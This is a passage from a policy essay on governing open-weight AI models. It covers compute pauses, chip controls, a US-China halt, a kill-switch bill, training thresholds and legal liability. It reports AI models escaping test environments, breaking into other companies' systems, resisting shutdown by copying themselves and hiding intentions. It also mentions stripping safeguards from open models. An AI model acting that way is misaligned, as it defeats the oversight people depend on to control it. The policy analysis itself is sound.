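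Some researchers think waiting for an emergency would be a mistake. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that developers should pause now, while models can break into technology companies' systems but are not yet willing or able to do something like shut down the power grid of the north-eastern United States. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Buterin's option works only if a clear warning comes early enough and the signing bodies act on it.

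### How far back a cut would take the world

Suppose the world's stock of computing power multiplies by *g* every year, and a pause leaves a fraction *r* of it running. That fraction equals the whole stock *t* years earlier, where *g*^*t* = 1/*r*, so *t* = log(1/*r*) / log *g*. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a 90% cut returns running computing power to its level log 10 / log 2.5, or about 2.5, years earlier. A 99% cut returns it to its level about 5 years earlier. In December 2026, a 90% cut would leave roughly the computing power of mid-2024, and a 99% cut would leave roughly that of December 2021.

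The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Growth in computing stock per year | Years undone by a 90% cut | Years undone by a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The calculation assumes steady growth throughout the period. It also treats all computing power as interchangeable, although much of what remained under a soft pause would be scattered consumer hardware, which is worse for training large models than a data centre with the same total speed.

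The most doubtful assumption is that a 90% cut would be possible. Suppose that from January 2027 every new industrial chip in the world needed signatures, while older chips went on working without them. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, ignoring consumer hardware and worn-out chips, the older chips would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. A 90% cut would become possible in mid-2029 and a 99% cut at the start of 2032. Fitting the control to existing hardware would shorten the wait, but the owners would have to cooperate.

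Scher and colleagues would object even then, because they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of uncontrolled chips, not their share of the total. The older chips would still be together in data centres, and could still train any model that people could train before the rule began.

Cutting computing power would also not return AI to an earlier state, because developers would keep their trained models and what they had learned. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers would need only a ninth as much by the end of a two-year pause. A laboratory left with a tenth of its computing power would then have the equivalent of 90% of what it had before, so the pause would have almost stopped working. After a 99% cut, it would have the equivalent of 9%. These efficiency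 gains would probably slow during a pause, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas, but a 99% cut is still much more convincing for a two-year pause.

### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose team includes a member of the campaign group PauseAI, have a narrower aim than Buterin. Their Compute Pause Button would stop people from training models with more than a set amount of computation, but would leave most other uses of AI chips alone. They mention 10^25 FLOP as one ceiling found in regulatory proposals. Experts would lower the ceiling as algorithms improved. If a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests after less training, for example, they would know the old limit had become too high.

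Chips could count their operations to enforce a cap on training computation. Each chip would attach a running total, or "receipt", to every intermediate result it passed on, so that an inspector could add up all the computation behind a finished model. Without such records, a developer could divide one large training run into many small ones that each stayed under the cap. A chip's licence could also expire after a set number of operations instead of on a fixed date. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a basic version could be ready within a year, but a well-funded opponent might defeat it.

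They are less confident about limiting how many chips can work together. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to train a model across separate groups of chips that gets similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. This is also a problem for Buterin's soft pause, because better distributed training would make the hardware outside the pause more useful.

The rest of the plan concerns the supply and sale of chips. Manufacturers would report their output to a global registry, officials would record each chip's owners, and cloud companies would check the identity of customers who wanted large amounts of computing power. Governments would also set production quotas, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled substances.

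Al Ramiah and colleagues divide each control into governance, enforcement and verification, and compare the division to income tax. Legislators decide what to tax, employers withhold the tax from wages, and auditors look for cheating. For cloud computing, a government would decide which customers needed checking, the cloud company would turn away anyone who refused to be checked, and inspectors would examine the company's records. Banks already work under similar rules, and in 2024 the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failing to follow them.

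### The proposed US-China halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. They propose a halt that could last decades, led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission.

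The upper limit is strict enough that OpenAI could not legally train gpt-oss-120b again, since doing so took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, though existing copies would remain.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to these facilities, because built-in mechanisms for verifying what chips are doing are not yet reliable. To find hidden chips, intelligence agencies would study sales records and electricity use, encourage whistleblowers and request inspections of suspicious sites.

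The agreement would also restrict research, which neither Buterin nor the Compute Pause Button proposes. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, since better algorithms would eventually allow people to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect those who reported violations. But AI can increasingly help with such research, and governments cannot monitor AI by interviewing people.

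### The House "kill switch" bill

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create a much more modest power, letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down particular AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, the sponsors also cited the June directive against Anthropic, in which they thought the Commerce Department had used an export law "awkwardly".

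The bill would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down completely.

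The department could issue an order after a "covered incident", which includes a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

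The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill exempts structured testing and covers systems offered to outsiders, whereas the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could argue that both exclusions protected it, although the government could reply that breaking into another company's servers was no longer part of a test. Switching a model off can also be technically difficult. Semafor points out that models have already tried to resist it, including by copying themselves elsewhere.

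The bill could stop a large host from serving an open-weight model, but it could not stop anyone from running a private copy. Each year, the department would have to consider how developers make their weights available and update the definitions, which might then cover more hosts. In an August statement, Lieu based his argument for urgency on hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

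### Whether governments would accept a pause

The most obvious objection to an international pause is that powerful states would not let anyone else switch off their computers. China and the United States both want AI for their armed forces, and three foreign or international bodies could stop that work by withholding a signature. Buterin answers that the limits would apply equally to everyone and do little harm until used. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to agree once they understand that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten their own countries, though they judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that their plan depends on political will that may not exist.

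A frightening accident might persuade governments to agree to a soft pause, but the pause would need years of preparation. Governments would have to install the hardware controls before the accident happened.

Even if they did agree, one country could cheat. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. Deeper cuts in computing power also make cheating more rewarding. If a pause left everyone else with 1% of the world's computing power and one government had hidden another 5%, that government would have five times as much as the rest of the world.

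Supporters reply that frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Inspections, export controls and sanctions could catch or deter many violators. Past arms control treaties offer some encouragement. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that 191 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that its inspectors uncovered secret facilities in Iran. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. But a treaty that most countries obey can still fail to stop the country that matters most. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003, and inspectors have since had to investigate chemical attacks in Syria.

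A country might also break the agreement openly. As long as the chips exist, it could resume work quickly and leave others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would also end harmless uses of AI, and they hope strong monitoring will be enough.

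Somebody could also abuse the power to pause. Under Buterin's design, one signing body could threaten to stop the world's data centres unless it got what it wanted, and the threat would become more frightening as economies came to depend on AI. An attacker who destroyed that body's signing key could cause a pause, by accident or on purpose. But a signing body could not single out a rival country or company, because its own allies' chips would stop too. That makes the soft pause harder to use for political favours than a system of individual licences.

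Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their proposed agreement, which would centralise hardware and track researchers. They argue that racing ahead is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This comparison is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that it is coming would see the agreement as trading a definite increase in surveillance for protection from a speculative danger.

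### What would build up during a pause

A pause could also create problems when it ends. If factories kept making chips and the stock continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, it would be 6.25 times as large after two years. All of those chips would start working once the three bodies signed again. If the pause had cut available computing power by 99%, that power would then jump 625-fold within days, just as developers were ready to try two years' worth of new ideas.

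Growth would probably be slower than that, because few customers want chips they cannot use. But governments and companies that expected the pause to end might keep buying so as not to fall behind. The production quotas in the Compute Pause Button would limit the stockpile. A gradual restart would also help, though Buterin's signatures allow either every chip to run or none. The bodies could keep his principle of equal treatment by signing permission for all chips to run at, say, a tenth of full speed, and raising the limit over time.

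Quotas would not prevent people from inventing better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, which would greatly reduce scientific freedom. Buterin proposes no such restriction. He wants people to spend the extra time building d/acc's defensive technologies, so that the world would be safer when the chips came back on.

### Slowing new models and stopping the misuse of old ones

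A pause could serve two purposes that need different controls. To slow the development of stronger models, governments have to limit large training runs, which only a few organisations can afford. To stop people from misusing existing models, governments have to limit inference, which almost anyone can do on a smaller scale.

The US-China agreement is designed to serve the first purpose while preserving access to current AI. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would need more invasive controls once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. This is a strong argument for acting before such a model exists, and especially before anyone publishes its weights.

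The Compute Pause Button also focuses on training, but includes a measure against leaks. Its "model locking" resembles FlexHEG's encrypted weights, except that chips would encrypt a new model during training and an oversight body would hold the key. Officials, not the developer, would then decide whether to publish the model, though the developer could still misuse it.

Buterin's pause would interrupt training and inference on the hardware it covered. A criminal who rented that hardware to run a downloaded model would lose access, along with every legitimate customer. Someone with a private copy could still run it on exempt or older machines, and the harm they could do would depend on the model's size. Anyone who still had a copy when the pause ended could run it on industrial chips again.

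## The case for rules triggered by dangerous capabilities

Under a conditional rule, developers could publish any model unless tests showed that it could help people cause a particular kind of serious harm, such as a biological attack. The developer would then have to add safeguards, delay the release or keep the weights private. This is more selective than an emergency pause, which would shut down a hospital's diagnostic system along with a dangerous training run.

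People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on "if-then commitments", in which a developer states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. A sceptic can promise to hold back any model that fails a test, because he expects every model to pass. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes this argument and adds that the commitments are only as good as the tests they rely on.

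A conditional rule also gives developers a reason to make weights safer to publish. If filtering hazardous material out of the training data keeps a model from triggering the rule, the developer can release it.

For open weights, though, the rule is only a partial alternative to withholding. A company can put filters around a hosted model that fails a test, but a developer whose open model fails may have to keep it private, in which case the rule is a way of deciding which weights to withhold.

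### How a threshold works

A threshold starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how AI would help them. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with only basic relevant training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the same people could have done using the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because each new model might add only a little to the one before, even if the total increase was large.

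The developer then needs a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack. Only some of them can use the model, and the researchers measure how much it raises the success rate.

Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 13 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10% to 26%, a gain of 16 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 31 points. If the developer considers a gain of 25 points intolerable, the trial doesn't settle whether the model reaches that threshold.

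This is one reason for a safety margin. The developer could apply the rule whenever the upper end of the interval passes 25 points, or set the trigger at a gain of 10. A wider margin will let fewer dangerous models through but hold back more harmless ones.

Someone must then decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews them and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision and have a commercial interest in releasing the model. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model rated "High". For a model rated "Critical", the next level up, it also requires them during development.

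OpenAI applied this procedure to gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the High threshold, and the company went ahead with the release.

Governments would need much more than one company's procedure to turn this into law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because it gives far less detail on how to define thresholds, measure abilities or qualify assessors than on how federal law would override state law.

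### Thresholds based on computing power

Most laws avoid this difficulty by using training computation to decide which models they cover. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, without assessing what the model might be able to do. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, US bills took their high computing thresholds from an executive order by President Biden and often add a test based on cost or revenue.

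| Rule | Training computation | Financial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Assess and reduce "systemic risks"; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
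| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Test for catastrophic risks; engage an independent evaluator; report critical incidents within 15 days |

The two state laws combine the approaches. A company's computation and revenue determine whether it must publish a safety framework, in which it sets its own capability thresholds. Neither law requires state approval before a model is released.

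The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to persuade the European Commission that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it poses systemic risk. Developers who publish their weights are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

People who modify someone else's model rarely come under the EU rule. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat them as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 10^25. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, far more than anyone needs to remove its refusals,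 would therefore take 6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. The test in the EU's product liability directive is more useful for this purpose because it depends on whether a change creates or increases a hazard, however little computation the change took.

The state laws are no better at covering modified copies. California counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning towards a model's total, so someone who alters a very large model might become a frontier developer, but few such people would meet the $500 million revenue threshold. CSIS notes that both states place duties only on developers, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that supplied computing power.

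Compute thresholds can also miss small models with dangerous capabilities. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. Such a model may still be good at something dangerous if its developer distilled it from a larger one or trained it for a narrow purpose. Biden's order allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

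Even the best models may now fall below the American thresholds. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A forum user pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that this figure includes the later stages of training, and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If so, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under California's law, but the law's duties for individual frontier models would not apply to most of its releases.

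Lowering the threshold would cover more models but also more developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected on November 30 that a 10^25 threshold was about a hundredth of the compute leading models used, and that small companies would find it harder than large ones to pay for compliance. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first objection, since most of the year's Claude models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Anthropic's financial test would also exempt most small companies, but the exemption has a drawback, because a small company can publish a dangerous model.

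Any fixed compute threshold will also become outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cited, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. In its June proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) concedes that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between the two. It shows how well a model predicts text before developers use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as coding. Each laboratory would agree not to push loss below a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a computing threshold, this limit would take account of more efficient pretraining. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit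 on loss. For example, loss does not reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning, and someone who downloads the weights can do more of that training later.

### Amodei's proposals and open weights

Anthropic's June framework would require large developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review the results. Anthropic offers several options for dealing with a model that fails: a government agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. To limit abuse of these powers, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or let it act only on listed violations and not on its own judgement of the risk.

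The framework never mentions open-weight models. Its definition of a developer would include a company that published weights and met the computing and financial tests, but some of the remedies would not work against such a company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting unsafe releases "blocked or reversed". An agency could block the publication of weights but could not reverse it. Under the framework, a model is also assessed in its deployed form, including any active safeguards. That suits a hosted service, but users can remove an open model's safeguards, so an evaluator who counted them would underestimate the danger.

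Amodei's July statement for Anthropic removed some of the doubt, because the mandatory tests he wanted would also cover open models. He added that testing would work only if it were global, so China's government would need to take part. He thought it might agree to, because biological weapons threaten China too.

Amodei's latest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further. It outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and measures to pace development at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

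Most of these measures would take effect while a company was developing a model, before it chose whether to publish the weights or host the model itself. They could therefore apply to an American developer of open models as easily as to Anthropic. An evaluator inside a company could also see a dangerous ability before outsiders could download the model, but Congress cannot place evaluators inside Moonshot AI in Beijing.

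### The Senate draft and the federal reviews

Senators were negotiating a similar power in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models.

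The senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether the power would cover open weights. The draft was meant for models with the most advanced capabilities, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were named as the companies that had them. If lawmakers define "most advanced" by comparison with the best closed models, a dangerous open model could fall outside the law because better closed models existed. A threshold based on a fixed level of capability would avoid this.

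The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to pass an AI law, though the White House may resist.

A milder bill from Senator Mark Warner, the Secure AI Act, defines frontier models by what they can do rather than by how much computation went into them. According to the law firm King & Spalding, companies would have to give the federal government access to these models, but could release them without its approval and would not have to fix problems the government found. The director of the National Security Agency would only offer guidance. The bill would help officials learn about a dangerous open model before its release.

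The Trump administration's voluntary reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, considers this illogical. He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that escaped from a badly configured cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no reason why that should exempt the new model from the same scrutiny. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

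MacCarthy accepts that tests mean little unless the government can ban models that fail. His ban would apply to platforms such as Hugging Face and to the large cloud companies, which US law can reach. He would also require any model sold in the United States, including Chinese models, to comply with US safety rules, partly to give the US government more leverage in talks with China. This might influence a Chinese company that wants American customers, but one that gives its weights away may have little American revenue to lose.

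### What the makers of open models have promised

Some developers of leading open models have made conditional promises of their own. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Z AI, then called Zhipu, was one of them, and MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent were not among the original signatories.

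In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry association. They promised measures such as adversarial testing and better security, but did not name any dangerous ability that would make them withhold a model. Outsiders could check whether a company had a testing team, but they had no stated threshold for judging whether it should withhold a model.

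Meta's February 2025 framework was more specific. If a model significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would limit access to a small research team until it had reduced the risk. That is a meaningful commitment from a company that publishes weights, but Meta wrote the rule, runs the tests and can change either.

Developers are least likely to follow voluntary thresholds when doing so would hurt their business. Suppose one developer withholds a model and a rival publishes an equally capable one the next week. The first has lost users without making anyone safer, and will find it harder to justify the same decision next time. Common thresholds enforced by law would reduce this problem within a country, but they could not prevent most dangerous open releases unless China adopted them too.

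### Waiting for the first serious harm

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger who worries about superintelligent AI, would let actual harm trigger the restrictions. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, and often excessively, once one begins. This makes campaigning for restrictions in advance difficult and unpopular, so he thinks people should do it only when waiting for the first warning would be too late.

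Alexander thinks superintelligence meets that condition, because a hostile AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He thinks criminal hacking doesn't, because if open models cause billions of dollars of damage, governments will restrict them long before the internet collapses. The restrictions may prove unnecessary if defenders use the same models to protect themselves. He expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but he values the independence they give users and thinks their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

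Biological attacks are a harder case for him. He notes that the median attack by a non-state group listed on Wikipedia killed no one, and that most of the usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale to mass killing. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. In his view, an attack that would once have killed one person would then kill two, and the government would panic and ban open weights.

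Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. The first AI-assisted attack could then be a catastrophe. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments.

A simple calculation shows how much that reply matters. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*λt*). With one attempt every two years and one year between the small danger and the large one, the chance of no warning is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If AI increased the rate to four attempts a year, the chance would fall to about 2%. Nobody knows either rate, and an attack would serve as a warning only if investigators discovered that AI had helped.

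Alexander's confidence in the government's reaction is also debatable. He cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the public reacting strongly after an incident. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but four months later it was still in committee. A deadly attack would create more pressure than a breach that killed nobody, but a law written in a panic might be worse than one prepared beforehand.

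A ban after the first attack would leave existing copies of the model in circulation. Alexander could reasonably answer that this model had caused only limited harm, and that the ban would prevent the release of much more dangerous models. That answer holds only if attackers cannot use the old model to do much more harm than they did the first time.

### What tests can miss after release

Rules based on tests have the same weakness. An evaluator studies a model for weeks or months, while the people who download it have years to fine-tune it and connect it to better tools. If the evaluator tests only the version that refuses harmful requests, the result may be a poor guide to the version a criminal will use. MacCarthy describes a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. The answer may not have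 been any good, but an evaluator testing the original model might have seen only a refusal.

MacCarthy still sees a point in testing, since people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. He is right that removable safeguards are better than none, because many users will never remove them. But a rule for publishing weights has to account for the users who will. Evaluators should therefore test the most dangerous version a skilled team can produce, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

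Even that test can include only the methods known at the time. A hosted model's safety margin has to last until the next assessment, which under Anthropic's framework would be at most six months away, while an open model's margin has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as the weights are useful.

The tests may also become too easy. If a model cannot complete a simple part of an attack, evaluators have good reason to think it could not help with the whole attack. Once models pass all such tests, evaluators need longer and more realistic trials to tell whether the danger is real, and a regulator must decide whether to allow publication before the results arrive. Allowing it could let developers publish dangerous models, while forbidding it would also delay harmless ones.

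A developer could use that time to offer the model as a hosted service and pay outsiders to fine-tune it and look for dangerous abilities. It would publish the weights only if they found none above the threshold. Open-weight users would have to wait several months, and the tests could not account for techniques not yet invented. But the developer could still change its mind before publishing.

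## Whether the law can deter someone who already has the weights

Liability can deter people who already have a model's weights only if a victim can identify the wrongdoer, bring them before a court and collect damages. The people most likely to misuse a model have good reason to make each of these steps difficult.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he cannot pay a court judgment against him. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell showed how this weakens deterrence in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person who has $30,000 can lose only $30,000, so liability gives him no more reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm than $30,000 of harm. He may take too little care, or take up a dangerous activity that he would avoid if he had to pay in full. Shavell found that under strict liability, someone with few enough assets takes no care at all.

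Shavell's model assumes that courts hold everyone who causes harm liable. In practice some wrongdoers escape because nobody finds or sues them, a problem that Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish from inability to pay. A simple formula covers both:

expected penalty = *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *q* is the chance that a court holds the wrongdoer liable, *H* is the harm, *A* is what he owns, and "min" means the smaller of the two. He faces the full cost of what he does only if the expected penalty equals *H*. The numbers in this table are invented:

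| Wrongdoer | Chance of liability | Harm | Assets | Expected penalty | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous criminal | 1% | $2 million | $20,000 | $200 | 0.01% |
| Large host | 30% | $2 million | $10 billion | $600,000 | 30% |
| Large host, catastrophe | 30% | $50 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

A court could correct the second case by multiplying the damages by 1/*q*. Ordering the host to pay $6.7 million would raise the expected penalty to the full $2 million. The same correction would lead to a $200 million judgment against the criminal, but his expected penalty would still be $200 because he has only $20,000 to lose. In the third case, even a very rich company is judgment-proof.

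Better detection alone would not deter this criminal either. Suppose he made $50,000 from the crime and hid it where no court could reach it. If the police caught everyone like him, he would lose his other $20,000 and still come out ahead.

### What prison adds

Prison works on people who have no money. If the criminal would give up $1 million to avoid his likely sentence, prison raises his expected penalty from $200 to $10,200. That is still less than the $50,000 he made, but now better detection helps. With a 5% chance of conviction, the expected penalty would be $51,000 and the crime would no longer pay.

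Criminal law also gives investigators powers that a private victim lacks. Police can search a home, seize a computer and ask foreign police for help, which makes them more likely to find the culprit. Prison also makes it hard for an offender to repeat the crime, whether or not the sentence deters anyone else.

But prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof than civil claimants, and someone who carelessly publishes a modified model will usually have committed no crime. The threat of prison also does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, or an intelligence officer acting on government orders. A criminal who is confident that nobody will trace him can ignore even a severe penalty.

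### Businesses that use open models

Deployers and hosts that serve the public are easy to find and usually have money, so the threat of damages should deter them. Finding out which models they use is much harder. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China spent seven months investigating American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. They explained in their November 2026 report that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing the model's origin.

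Spending figures can reveal little about how widely people use Chinese AI models, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but both it and the delivery company DoorDash told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only because an independent developer recognised it. All three are lawful businesses with little to hide, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts of the investigators' report it reviewed, that any of them had broken a law.

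Hidden use of a model is less of a problem for a plaintiff than for a regulator. A guest harmed by Airbnb's assistant knows to sue Airbnb, and her lawyers can demand the name of the model once the case is under way. A regulator that wants to warn everyone using a faulty model may not know which companies use it. The committees' chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list for buyers the models in a product and where they came from. This would also help a victim who wanted to sue the developer or the person who modified the model.

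The choice between negligence and strict liability matters for small deployers, who may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a start-up has $300,000 and its product has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm. A $20,000 precaution would cut the chance to 5%, which makes it worth taking because it prevents an expected $50,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the start-up only 5% of $300,000, or $15,000, so the start-up will not take it. Under negligence, a start-up that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the harm occurs, so it saves 10% of $300,000, or $30,000, which is more than the precaution costs.

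This is why Shavell thinks the problem is less serious under negligence, and it counts against making small deployers strictly liable. But in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that negligence can lead to less care than strict liability in more realistic models. My example also assumes that a court would know exactly which precaution to demand, which is a lot to expect with a new technology.

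An organisation that runs a model only for its own staff is also worth suing, if anyone learns what happened. Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, which gives a hospital, for example, a reason to keep track of who uses its models and how. That may take some effort, as DoorDash reported 25 Chinese model families in use that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. But if an employee takes a copy home to commit fraud, a court may decide that the fraud had nothing to do with the job. The victim would then have to sue the employee, who may have little money.

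### Criminals who hide

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine software designed for testing a company's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC's statement shows that open models are already part of ordinary cybercrime, but it does not separate attackers who run their own copies from those who buy access to somebody else's.

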